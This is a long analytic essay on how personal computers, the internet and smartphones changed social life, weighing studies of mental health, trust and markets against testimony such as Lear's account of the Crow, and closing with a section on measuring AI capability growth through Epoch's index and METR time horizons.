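Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If students' mental health worsened by 3 points at a college that had just received Facebook and by 1 point over the same months at a college still waiting for it, the method attributes the extra 2 points to Facebook. This is valid only if mental health at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

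After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with time on the platform. It was larger among students who lived off campus or had less money, who might compare themselves unfavourably with others. Students also came to think that their peers drank more. The researchers suggest that Facebook made other people's social lives look enviable.

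The service they studied was quite unlike a modern app. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, it had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts and no general photo sharing. It also came before the iPhone, so students mostly used it on computers. If Braghieri and colleagues are right, the harm didn't require a device that people carried everywhere. Phones may have increased the harm, but their study can't measure by how much.

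Mobile internet spread unevenly too. Third-generation (3G) networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and send video from their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) compared the growth of 3G coverage in 2,232 regions of 116 countries with about 840,000 interviews from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained coverage over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6.4 points.

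Guriev and colleagues also used lightning to check whether governments had lost trust for some other reason in the places where phone companies happened to build masts. Lightning damages equipment and slows the building of networks but has no obvious connection with politics, and the results agreed with the main findings. 3G did not reduce confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet, did not reduce trust in governments.

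The effect on trust depended on what citizens could learn online. It disappeared where governments censored the internet, and it was stronger where they censored only newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. So trust fell partly because citizens learned the truth. This explanation fits Europe's election results less well. Across 102 parliamentary elections, the decade's growth in 3G coverage took 4.7 points from the governing party's share of the vote in an average region, and gave 4.6 points to right-wing populists and 3.6 to left-wing ones. Other opposition parties gained nothing, and better information about a government's failings doesn't explain why only populists should benefit.

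Ordinary mobile phones had better effects in the Indian state of Kerala. At 7:45 a.m. on 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at the beach market of Badagara had no buyers for their sardines, so they dumped their catch in the sea. They had no way of knowing that 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, calculated that an average boat could have earned as much as 3,400 rupees more, about $94 at the time, by sailing to the next beach.

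Phone companies then built masts along the coast, close enough for crews to call from the sea, and by 2001 more than 60% of boats used mobile phones to arrange sales. After the phones arrived, the standard deviation of prices across markets fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less. Fishermen had been throwing away 5 to 8% of each day's catch, and this waste stopped. Their profits rose by 8% on average, and the price to consumers fell by 4%. Critics have since disputed both Jensen's methods and his account of how fishermen used phones, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

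### The price of giving something up

Choice experiments try to put a value on the free services that GDP leaves out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published the best-known of these experiments in 2019, in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*. They offered each person a choice between keeping a service and going without it for a year in return for a certain sum. Different people saw different sums, and the sum at which half would accept gives the median value. The results for Americans in 2017 included these:

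| Service given up for a year | Median payment required |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All email | $8,414 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 |
| All social media | $322 |

Most of these choices were hypothetical. Nobody could take search engines away from respondents, so they had no reason to think hard about whether $15,000 would be enough. For Facebook, the researchers made the choice real by telling people that one respondent in 200 would have their choice carried out. They paid those selected only if their accounts stayed inactive. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and about $38 in 2017.

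At $38 a month, giving up Facebook for a year comes to $456, more than people in another survey wanted for giving up all social media, including Facebook, for a year. Part of the gap arises because the Facebook experiment included only Facebook users, while many people in the other survey cared little about social media. But the mismatch is a reason not to multiply such answers by the population and add the result to GDP.

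The wording of the question also affects the answers. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, and their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The median value of search was more than a quarter of a typical American household's income in 2017, and few families would pay that much. Adding up the rows of the table would not give the services' combined value, because someone who has lost digital maps will need search engines more.

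People may also misjudge what they would miss. In the 2018 trial, people who had spent four weeks off Facebook asked for less money to stay off it again. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual methods may overstate how much users benefit. But an experiment that paid people to go a month without email might well find the opposite.

### How couples meet and how much time friends spend together

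Some of the largest changes have no control group. Using his national surveys, *How Couples Meet and Stay Together*, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld reported in 2019 with Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen that about 2% of American heterosexual couples who met in 1995 had met online, compared with 22% in 2009 and 39% in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017. The figures for earlier years rely on memories from long ago and may miss couples who separated quickly.

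These descriptive figures show that meeting strangers on a website replaced much of the introducing that friends and relatives used to do, but not whether people ended up happier or more often alone. The internet almost certainly made the change possible, since nobody could meet online before it existed.

Time-use surveys, in which people report everything they did on one day, are harder to interpret. Viji Diane Kannan and Peter Veazie found that Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003, 34 minutes in 2019 and 20 minutes in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Smartphones arrived during the same period, but so did cheap film streaming, and many families faced higher rents and longer working lives. Participants in Castelo and colleagues' trial saw more of other people once they lost mobile internet, which makes it plausible that phones account for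 some of the decline but doesn't show that they account for most of it.

### Haidt and Odgers on adolescent mental health

Mental health has worsened among young Americans over roughly the same years. Braghieri and colleagues cite a government survey in which the number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media. He thinks that between about 2010 and 2015 they replaced a childhood of play with one spent on phones. The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book in *Nature* and wrote that the research doesn't support his claim. She thinks Haidt has mistaken correlation for cause, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

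*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* concludes that researchers often find similar correlations but disagree about what they mean. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his collaborators answered that this analysis combines boys with girls and television with social media. Among girls who use social media, they put the correlation at about 0.2, which explains 4% of the variation.

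A correlation of 0.2 between social media use and unhappiness would matter for policy if social media caused the unhappiness, because nearly every teenager is exposed, but not if unhappiness caused the social media use. Experiments should show which causes which, but they have mostly tested adults and college students. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed trials lasting a day, when people may feel withdrawal, with trials lasting weeks, which more often show a benefit. The pouch study gives this objection some support, because well-being in that study fell before it rose.

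Haidt's best evidence is a study of Facebook's spread through colleges, because it measures what happened when a whole community joined. The study estimates, in a rough calculation that it describes as resting on strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. Odgers can cite a study by Matti Vuorre and Przybylski, who followed Facebook's growth in 72 countries and almost a million people's well-being from 2008 to 2019 and found no sign of widespread harm. Their data also include community-wide effects, but national averages could easily hide damage to teenage girls, who are a small part of any population.

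On this evidence, social media probably harms some young people, and Odgers is too sceptical about cause and effect in the case of the college students of 2004 to 2006. Haidt's larger claim, that phones are the main cause of an international decline in adolescent mental health, goes well beyond what anyone has shown. Even if the 24% estimate is right, other causes account for about three-quarters of the increase.

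### When everyone else keeps a phone

Haidt's argument also concerns something that most of the trials can't test. He thinks a teenager suffers partly because friends have phones, whether or not the teenager has one. Suppose a girl's well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 depends on both, with these invented scores:

| | Her friends have smartphones | Nobody has a smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| She has a smartphone | 7 | – |
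| She has none | 6 | 9 |

A perfectly run trial that took away her phone would find that her well-being fell from 7 to 6, because she missed messages and invitations while her friends kept scrolling. The trial would correctly show that losing a phone harms the person who loses it, but she and all her friends would be better off if none of them had one. With other numbers, the trial could mislead in the opposite direction, for example if people without phones relied on friends to look up train times.

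Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure this difference in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than a thousand American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others at their college stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they were willing to pay $28 for nearly everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok together, and $10 for Instagram. A conventional choice experiment would have recorded only the $59 and $47, and economists would have counted those amounts as benefits of the two apps.

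Benefits can also depend on how many people have the technology. If researchers in Kerala had given a phone to one fisherman, he could have sailed to the beach with the highest price every morning and made far more than 8% extra. Once most boats had phones, their crews did the same and the price gaps closed. A trial with a few phones would have overstated the gain to each owner and would not have shown the fall in sardine prices.

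Roll-out studies avoid part of the problem, because a whole college or region changes at once. But difference-in-differences subtracts any effect that occurs everywhere at the same time. If Facebook changed American journalism or politics in 2005, that change also affected students at colleges that didn't have Facebook yet, so the comparison cancels out the effect. The method also needs places that don't have the technology yet, and the United States has hardly any left without smartphones.

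Taking phones away now would also not recreate the conditions that existed before them. A volunteer who switches off mobile internet in 2026 still lives in a town that has removed its phone boxes, has friends who no longer arrange days ahead when and where to meet, and may need an app to park the car.

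## Testimony about ways of life that ended, and whether the three technologies fit

Some people who lost a whole way of life have described what the loss was like. Unlike a volunteer who blocks mobile internet for two weeks, they know that what they lost won't come back. Their testimony gives "the end of a world" a more definite meaning than nostalgia can. It also sets a high standard, which the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone may not meet.

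### The end of a world and the end of the world

Ernesto de Martino spent his last years studying how people imagine the end of the world, from early Christians to psychiatric patients. He died in 1965 with his book on the subject unfinished. His collaborators published his notes in 1977, as Nicolas Guilhot (2024) recounts in *The man who lived at the end of history*. The first English translation, *The End of the World*, appeared in 2023.

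In a passage that Antonio Fanelli (2020) quotes, De Martino describes the end of "a" world as a normal part of human cultural history. Felice Cimatti's *The Lure of Nothingness* (2021) gives the example of someone who lived through the collapse of the Soviet Union. That person lost a particular social order but could learn to live in the next one.

Cultures help people through such endings by giving them a place in a larger story. In myths of eternal return, for example, each destruction of the world leads to its renewal. Early Christians expected history to end with the coming of God's kingdom, and Guilhot explains that this belief gave them duties in the meantime.

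Nothing follows the end of "the" world. Rivera García calls this end an apocalypse without an *eschaton*, meaning without a final state in which people are rescued or fulfilled. People lose the ability to live in any cultural world, including a new one.

De Martino called that ability "presence". Cimatti explains it with the example of a tree in a meadow. A person normally sees the tree as firewood, shade or something beautiful, because other people have taught her what trees are for. In a crisis of presence, those shared meanings fail. The tree seems alien to her, and she no longer knows what to do with it or anything else.

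De Martino's best-known example comes from a drive through Calabria, in southern Italy. He and his companions were unsure of the road and persuaded an old shepherd to get into the car and guide them to a junction. The shepherd grew distrustful, and then terrified, when he could no longer see the bell tower of his village, Marcellinara. He kept his head out of the window as they drove him back, and calmed down only when the tower came into view.

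The story shows that presence can fail even when nothing has been destroyed, since the tower was standing all along. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because an old man in a car full of strangers had other reasons to be afraid, and we have only the driver's account.

De Martino's end of "the" world differs from human extinction, because a population could lose the ability to give its life any meaning and still be alive. Rivera García reports that de Martino saw nuclear war as perhaps the most extreme form of an ending without rescue, but Guilhot thinks de Martino worried more about a culture's failure to imagine a new beginning than about physical catastrophe. De Martino did consider a cosmic disaster that would leave nobody to begin again. In a passage that Stefania Consigliere (2015) quotes in *La fine di un mondo*, he answers that humanity's last gesture should then be an attempt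 to start over. His answer is brave, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely such a disaster is.

Consigliere also suggests why people confuse the two endings. She writes that the last of the Mohicans makes Western readers melancholy, whereas the thought of the last Westerner terrifies them, because they take their own world for the only one. Similarly, in *Book Review: The End of the World*, Roberto Evangelista (2024) reads de Martino as saying that capitalist civilisation has no myths about its own end and can picture it only as the end of humankind. That may explain some talk of doom, but it doesn't rule out a real danger.

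In *De Martino e l'Antropocene*, Francesco Remotti (2022) criticises de Martino for judging other cultures by European standards and for dismissing cyclical ideas of time as lazy. This criticism is a good reason to compare de Martino's theory with the words of people who lost a world themselves.

### "After this nothing happened"

Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow people of the American West, told his life story in old age to the writer Frank Linderman, who published it in 1930. The story stops when the Crow moved onto a reservation in the 1880s, although Plenty Coups lived until 1932. When Linderman urged him to go on, he answered, "when the buffalo went away the hearts of my people fell to the ground", and added, "After this nothing happened."

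A great deal did happen to him. He farmed, led delegations to Washington and helped the Crow keep much of their land. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear asks what the statement could mean if it were true and not just an expression of sadness.

Lear writes that the Crow used to hunt buffalo and fight neighbouring peoples to protect their hunting grounds. A warrior won honour by "counting coups", which meant performing particular brave acts against an enemy. In one, he planted a stick in the ground during a battle and had to hold that spot or die. The philosopher Charles Taylor (2007), in *A Different Kind of Courage*, stresses how much else depended on war. Girls and boys were named after famous exploits, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and success in war was the main subject of prayer.

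On the reservation, the Crow no longer hunted or went to war. Lear compares two ways someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. In the first, the restaurant has run out because the last buffalo is dead. In the second, restaurants no longer exist, so nothing anyone says could count as ordering. The Crow were in the second situation. A man could still push a stick into the soil, but with no enemy to recognise it as a boundary, the act could neither succeed nor fail as counting coups. Lear concludes that the Crow had lost the concepts they needed to tell a story about their lives, and that in terms of those concepts "nothing happened" was accurate.

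Two other Crow witnesses described something similar. The warrior Two Leggings told a different recorder, "Nothing happened after that. We just lived." The medicine woman Pretty Shield said that the Crow had never struck their children. But when one of her granddaughters went to a dance with a bad young man after being forbidden to, Pretty Shield fetched her home and beat her with a saddle strap. She was ashamed afterwards and said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." *When the buffalo went away*, a blog essay by vishalblog on Lear's book, quotes both statements.

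Pretty Shield was describing her own behaviour as well as complaining about the young, as grandparents everywhere do. She had broken a rule she still believed in, because the old ways of guiding a child no longer worked and she had no others. Her testimony also shows the loss reached people who had never been warriors.

Lear's reading of Plenty Coups is much less certain than the words themselves. In vishalblog's fuller quotation, Plenty Coups went on to say that there was little singing anywhere, and that Linderman already knew that part of his life. A grieving man who didn't want to discuss the subject could have said the same. Lear told Suzanne Shanahan, in *Radical Hope Retrospective*, that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant and was working out what he might have meant if he was trying to say something true. *Radical Hope* is therefore better at explaining what such a loss would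 be than at proving that every Crow experienced it.

Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear blurs the difference between a way of life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible. A man whose wife dies can't have his marriage back but understands why he wanted it, while a man who has fallen out of love may be unable to understand what he saw in her. Dreyfus argues that both of Lear's restaurant examples describe a way of life that has become impossible, not unintelligible, since a customer could miss restaurants in either case.

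Dreyfus seems to be right that the old life still made sense to Plenty Coups, who offered to tell Linderman much more about war and horse stealing. But Dreyfus asks only whether people can still understand their past. Pretty Shield understood hers but couldn't use it to make sense of the present.

### The survival of the Crow and the role of conquest

One objection to calling this the end of a world is that the Crow are still there. They have a reservation in Montana and a college where Crow teachers teach Crow history. Plenty Coups prepared them for change. As a boy he had a dream which foretold that the old life would end, but that the Crow would survive if they listened to others and learned from them, as the chickadee does. He later encouraged young Crow to go to university so that white Americans could not use superior knowledge to oppress them.

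Lear saw one result more than a century after the move to the reservation. The Field Museum in Chicago held an exhibition of Crow art and history curated by Nina Sanders, the museum's first Crow curator. She had argued for a year over how to present it. At a ceremony, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today."

The Crow survived, so they did not suffer what de Martino called the end of "the" world. The dream did what he thought myths should do, because it gave people a reason to act before anyone knew what the new life would be like. But the survival of the people doesn't show that their old world survived. Nobody restored the herds or the wars, and Lear thinks that Plenty Coups could not have imagined an exhibition as a way of counting coups. The Crow took about a hundred years to find a new use for an old word. Their future isn't assured either. When Lear first spoke at the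 college, tribal elders wanted to know how the Jews had survived as a people.

The other objection is that the Crow lost their world to conquest, not to a technology. Dreyfus blames the American government, and Taylor says the Crow were more or less pressured into giving up hunting. Railways and rifles helped commercial hunters destroy the herds, but the government confined the Crow to a reservation and in 1883 issued rules against ceremonies such as the Sun Dance. Americans adopted smartphones without military coercion.

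This is a strong reason not to treat the Crow and smartphone users as fellow victims. It matters less to the question of what it means for a world to end, since a way of life can disappear for many reasons. The Crow way of life itself owed much to an earlier innovation. The Crow acquired horses only in the eighteenth century, and horses transformed their hunting and warfare. The world Plenty Coups mourned, with its mounted hunts and horse raids, was perhaps 150 years old.

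### Four tests

None of these writers gives a checklist for deciding whether a world has ended. The following four tests are derived from their accounts:

1. **Activities:** the activities at the centre of people's lives become impossible, as buffalo hunting and war did for the Crow.
2. **Standards:** the old roles and standards of a good life no longer make sense of what people do, as Pretty Shield found when she tried to raise a grandchild.
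3. **Refusal:** people can't refuse the change.
4. **Reversal:** nobody can undo it.

The first two tests measure how much people have lost, and the other two measure how hard it is for them to refuse or reverse the change. The distinction matters because people can lose very little from a change they can't escape. City dwellers can't opt out of street lighting, for example, but few would say it ended their world.

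It also matters how much of a person's life depended on the world that ended. Taylor imagines a virtuoso violinist who loses the whole world of classical concerts. It would be a hard blow, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a successful businesswoman, because none of those roles depends on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such alternatives, since even being a good father meant passing on the skills of war. Taylor calls the decline of mining villages in Wales and West Virginia a "less drastic" version of the same kind of loss.

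Applied to the general population of a rich country such as the United States, the tests give these results:

| Test | Personal computer | Internet | Smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Only in some trades. Office workers still write letters, but few people can earn a living by typing them for others. | Only in some trades and places. Many towns can no longer support a newspaper. | Mostly no. People can still spend a day out of reach, but they have to plan it. |
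| Standards | No, except within a few crafts whose skills lost their use. | Mostly no. People still know what a good reporter or a good friend is. | Partly. People disagree about how soon a friend should reply, but not about what friendship is for. |
| Refusal | Yes in most office jobs, but households could put off buying one for years. | Largely yes. Employers, banks and public offices expect people to be online. | Hard for one person, but possible for an organised group. |
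| Reversal | Yes for the old trades, whose equipment and training have mostly gone. | Probably yes. Too many other services now depend on it. | Partly no. Schools can restrict phones, but towns have removed their phone boxes. |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and an average can hide a group whose whole life changed.

### Typesetters, typists and local newspapers

Until the 1970s, most large newspapers set their type on Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in hot metal. Operators used a 90-key keyboard, arranged differently from a typewriter's, and needed years to become fast. The *New York Times* set its last pages this way one night in July 1978. A film about that night, *Farewell, Etaoin Shrdlu*, takes its name from the first two columns of keys. In it, a printer with 26 years' experience says that everything he learned is now locked up in a little box called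 a computer.

The printers' union had agreed in 1974 to let the paper automate in return for lifetime job guarantees. The printers therefore kept their wages but lost their craft, which makes them an unusually clear case. In the composing room, they meet all four tests. Someone can still operate a Linotype in a museum, but no newspaper needs the lines of type, so the speed and accuracy that once earned respect no longer have a use. But a printer could still go home and be the same father, neighbour and baseball fan as before.

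The personal computer didn't cause this loss. The *Times* used larger computer systems, and few households had a computer in 1978. Personal computers affected typesetting after 1985, when page-layout software and affordable laser printers let small offices do work they used to send to specialist firms.

Typists lost their occupation in a different way, because managers began to type their own letters and nearly everyone came to be expected to know how to type. The American government's household survey counted about 900,000 typists in 1983, almost all of them women. Forty years later, a survey of employers counted roughly 40,000 people working as word processors and typists. The surveys use different methods, but that could not explain so large a fall. Some typists lost good jobs and close colleagues, while others were probably glad to leave the typing pool. Few seem to have left testimony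 like that of the printers.

The internet did similar damage to local newspapers, mainly by taking their advertising. Websites such as Craigslist offered free classified ads, while newspapers had relied on paid ones to fund much of their reporting. In 2025, Northwestern University's journalism school counted almost 3,500 American newspapers that had closed in two decades, nearly 40% of the total. It found 213 counties with no local news source.

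In those counties, residents may no longer be able to read about last night's council meeting over breakfast. But like Dreyfus's widower, they can still describe what they have lost, and they want it back. A reporter who started a news website there tomorrow would try to be accurate and fair for the same reasons as before, and in some places people have founded new local news sites to replace what was lost.

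### Growing up before phones

Adolescence is a better candidate than any occupation, because it involves friendship, family, school and courtship. In the late 1970s, 52% of American pupils in their last year of school saw their friends almost every day. By 2017, 28% did, according to the psychologist Jean Twenge, who found that the fall was steepest after 2010. We can't tell from these figures how much of the fall phones caused, for the same reasons that the time-use surveys are hard to interpret.

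Testimony about childhood before smartphones is also harder to rely on than that of Plenty Coups, who had lived as an adult on both sides of the change he described. Most people who describe that childhood are comparing their own youth with somebody else's, and adults have always tended to think well of their own youth. Today's teenagers never lived the earlier life, so they can describe the present but not what it was like to lose the past.

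The college students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together still understood quite well what a different social life would be like, but they had no way to coordinate leaving. That makes refusal hard for a single teenager, but it doesn't show that the old standards have stopped making sense.

The change has also proved partly reversible. Besides the American school bans, an Australian law that took effect in December 2025 requires large social media platforms to keep out children under 16. Some children will get around it, and it won't bring back the streets of 1985. No law could have given the Crow back their buffalo, but a government can still change the terms on which children use these services.

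### The Marubo and the Amish

The Marubo, a people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon, resemble the Crow in that one change can threaten many parts of their life at once. In their villages, people who don't hunt, fish and plant don't eat, so anything that takes up the day can have this effect. They began receiving satellite internet in September 2023. Nine months later, Jack Nicas reported in the *New York Times* that they used it to call for help after snakebites, to teach and to talk to distant relatives. Older people complained that the young had become lazy and spent their afternoons on their phones.

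Marubo leaders responded by limiting the connection to two hours in the morning, five hours in the evening and all day on Sunday. One elder criticised the internet but asked that nobody take it away. Enoque Marubo, who had helped to bring it, thought it would do more good than harm, but said going back was no longer an option.

Nicas had mentioned one leader's worry that young men were sharing pornographic videos. More than a hundred websites turned this into a story about a tribe addicted to pornography. Enoque Marubo called the claims untrue and prejudiced, and the *Times* published a second article saying they were false. In May 2025 the Marubo sued the *Times* and two of the other outlets, arguing that the newspaper's original report had portrayed them as unable to cope with the internet. The *Times* defended the report as sensitive and nuanced.

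The dispute shows why secondhand testimony should be treated with caution. Outsiders were quick to announce the ruin of the Marubo, who themselves described both benefits and problems and had already begun to manage the problems. On the evidence so far, the internet has disrupted their central activities without making them impossible. Reversal looks less likely if Enoque Marubo is right. After only a few years, it is too early to tell how the change will affect their standards of a good life.

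The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, show that a community can refuse a technology or accept only part of it. Each congregation of a few dozen families has its own rules, which its members reaffirm twice a year before communion. The sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided around 1910 that members should not have telephones at home. Later many congregations allowed several families to share a phone in a small outdoor hut, which let them call a doctor without having calls interrupt dinner.

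Some congregations have treated computers similarly, letting businesses use machines for writing letters and keeping accounts that can't go online. Smartphones are harder to control because members can hide them in a pocket and because they combine almost everything the rules keep apart.

Amish refusal works because the whole congregation takes part, but baptised members who persistently break the rules may be shunned by their own families. Since 1972 the Amish have also relied on a Supreme Court decision that lets their children leave school after the eighth grade. They live among neighbours who have phones and cars, and often pay them for lifts. Most people have no such community, so the Amish example doesn't show that an ordinary office worker could do the same.

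### Altered lives or an ended world

The best case that a world ended begins with the everyday solitude that Mendelson missed, and it doesn't depend on showing that people are now unhappy. People kept their plans because they had no way to change them at the last minute. They met their partners through friends, and learned what was happening in their town from the same few newspaper pages as their neighbours. This way of life ended without anyone voting to end it, and one person can't bring it back because it depended on other people living the same way.

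Taylor's review gives another argument for this side. Modern societies teach people to admire those who can reinvent themselves and to see a lost occupation as an opportunity. People raised this way may not notice how much they have lost. So the fact that most of us adapted cheerfully to smartphones is weaker evidence than it seems that nothing important ended.

The best argument that the three technologies changed people's way of life without ending it starts with how much people kept. Someone who fell asleep in 1990 and woke today would need help to buy a train ticket, but would know what it means to be a good parent, a loyal friend or an honest shopkeeper. She could go back to her church, her football club and her family. Even when people complain about phones, they apply old standards. A father who looks at his phone during dinner annoys his family because they still think he should be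 listening to them.

The two sides can agree on most of the facts: some activities disappeared, individuals had little choice, and much of the change is permanent. They disagree about the test of standards, which decides whether a world has ended. If people can still use the old ideas of a good life to decide what to do and to recognize when they have failed, their world has changed but they still live in it. By that test, the three technologies ended some smaller worlds, such as the Linotype operators' composing room, but not the world of the general population. The people who belonged to those smaller worlds can quite reasonably say that their world ended.

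That verdict is firmer for adults who remember 1990 than for their grandchildren. Standards can disappear unnoticed, because people who never held them don't feel the loss. Many people used to visit friends without warning and saw it as a sign of affection. If someone born in 2015 can't understand how anyone could have been so rude, a small part of the old world has become unintelligible in the sense Dreyfus meant.

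## Measurements of AI capability

People had years to adjust to personal computers and smartphones. How long they will have with AI depends partly on whether its abilities grow in jumps, at a rising rate or along a smooth trend. Researchers have better records of AI's progress than of the steam engine's or the cotton gin's because they can test each new model soon after its release, though choosing what to measure is harder than running the tests.

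### An index and a length of time

The simplest measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 37 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

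The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

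The size of a point on the index is set by convention. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours instead of points. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks and then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

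The time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). That is more than ten doublings in about four years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. But these horizons are for tasks a model completes half the time, which isn't reliable enough for most jobs. At a success rate of 80%, Todd puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about one hour.

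### Eight curves through four measures

In April 2026, Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures to test whether progress had sped up. The measures were its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola like the one AI Impacts had fitted to the size of warships.

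A flexible curve can pass close to almost any set of points, so Epoch fitted each curve to only the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. Then it added one more result and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For these, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Progress therefore jumped and changed its growth rate, as the temperature record for superconductors did in 1987.

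Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't recently trained models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The exception matters because the other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This lets developers train models on an enormous scale with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

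On individual measures, several steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that the growth rate changed once and then stayed constant, whereas a steepening curve implies that it is still rising. Data up to early 2026 couldn't show which was right.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, because it was good at breaking into software. The company keeps its own version of Epoch's index, which probably contains more programming tasks. In the technical report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which means the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

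Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the same trend, or less than a month ahead. This did not reverse the jump, because Mythos Preview was still the company's best model. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger. If its size explains the jump, Anthropic achieved some progress earlier without necessarily raising the long-run rate. Todd also considers whether the jump was due to chance or to Anthropic catching up with rivals. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, which covers every company, Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend.

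The jump was clearer in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure how well a model writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known weakness.

Finding weaknesses is a different skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious weaknesses than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

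### Why large jumps can look small

None of these leads is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. However, measuring a jump in years makes it look small whenever the earlier trend is steep.

The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the previous trend partly because explosives had improved so slowly before it. If METR's time horizon rose overnight by the same factor as the bomb's improvement over earlier explosives, about 2,250, it would go from 12 hours to 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. But at one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow that much in less than four years anyway, so the jump would fall well short of the ten years of progress needed for a moderate discontinuity. A ten-year jump would take 30 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about a billion.

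The lack of a ten-year jump in AI is therefore weak evidence of how disruptive its progress is. If a hospital takes a year to replace insecure software, the horizon will double three times before it finishes, even if progress stays on trend. The slope of the trend matters more to the hospital than whether any single model beat it.

### Sudden success from steady improvement

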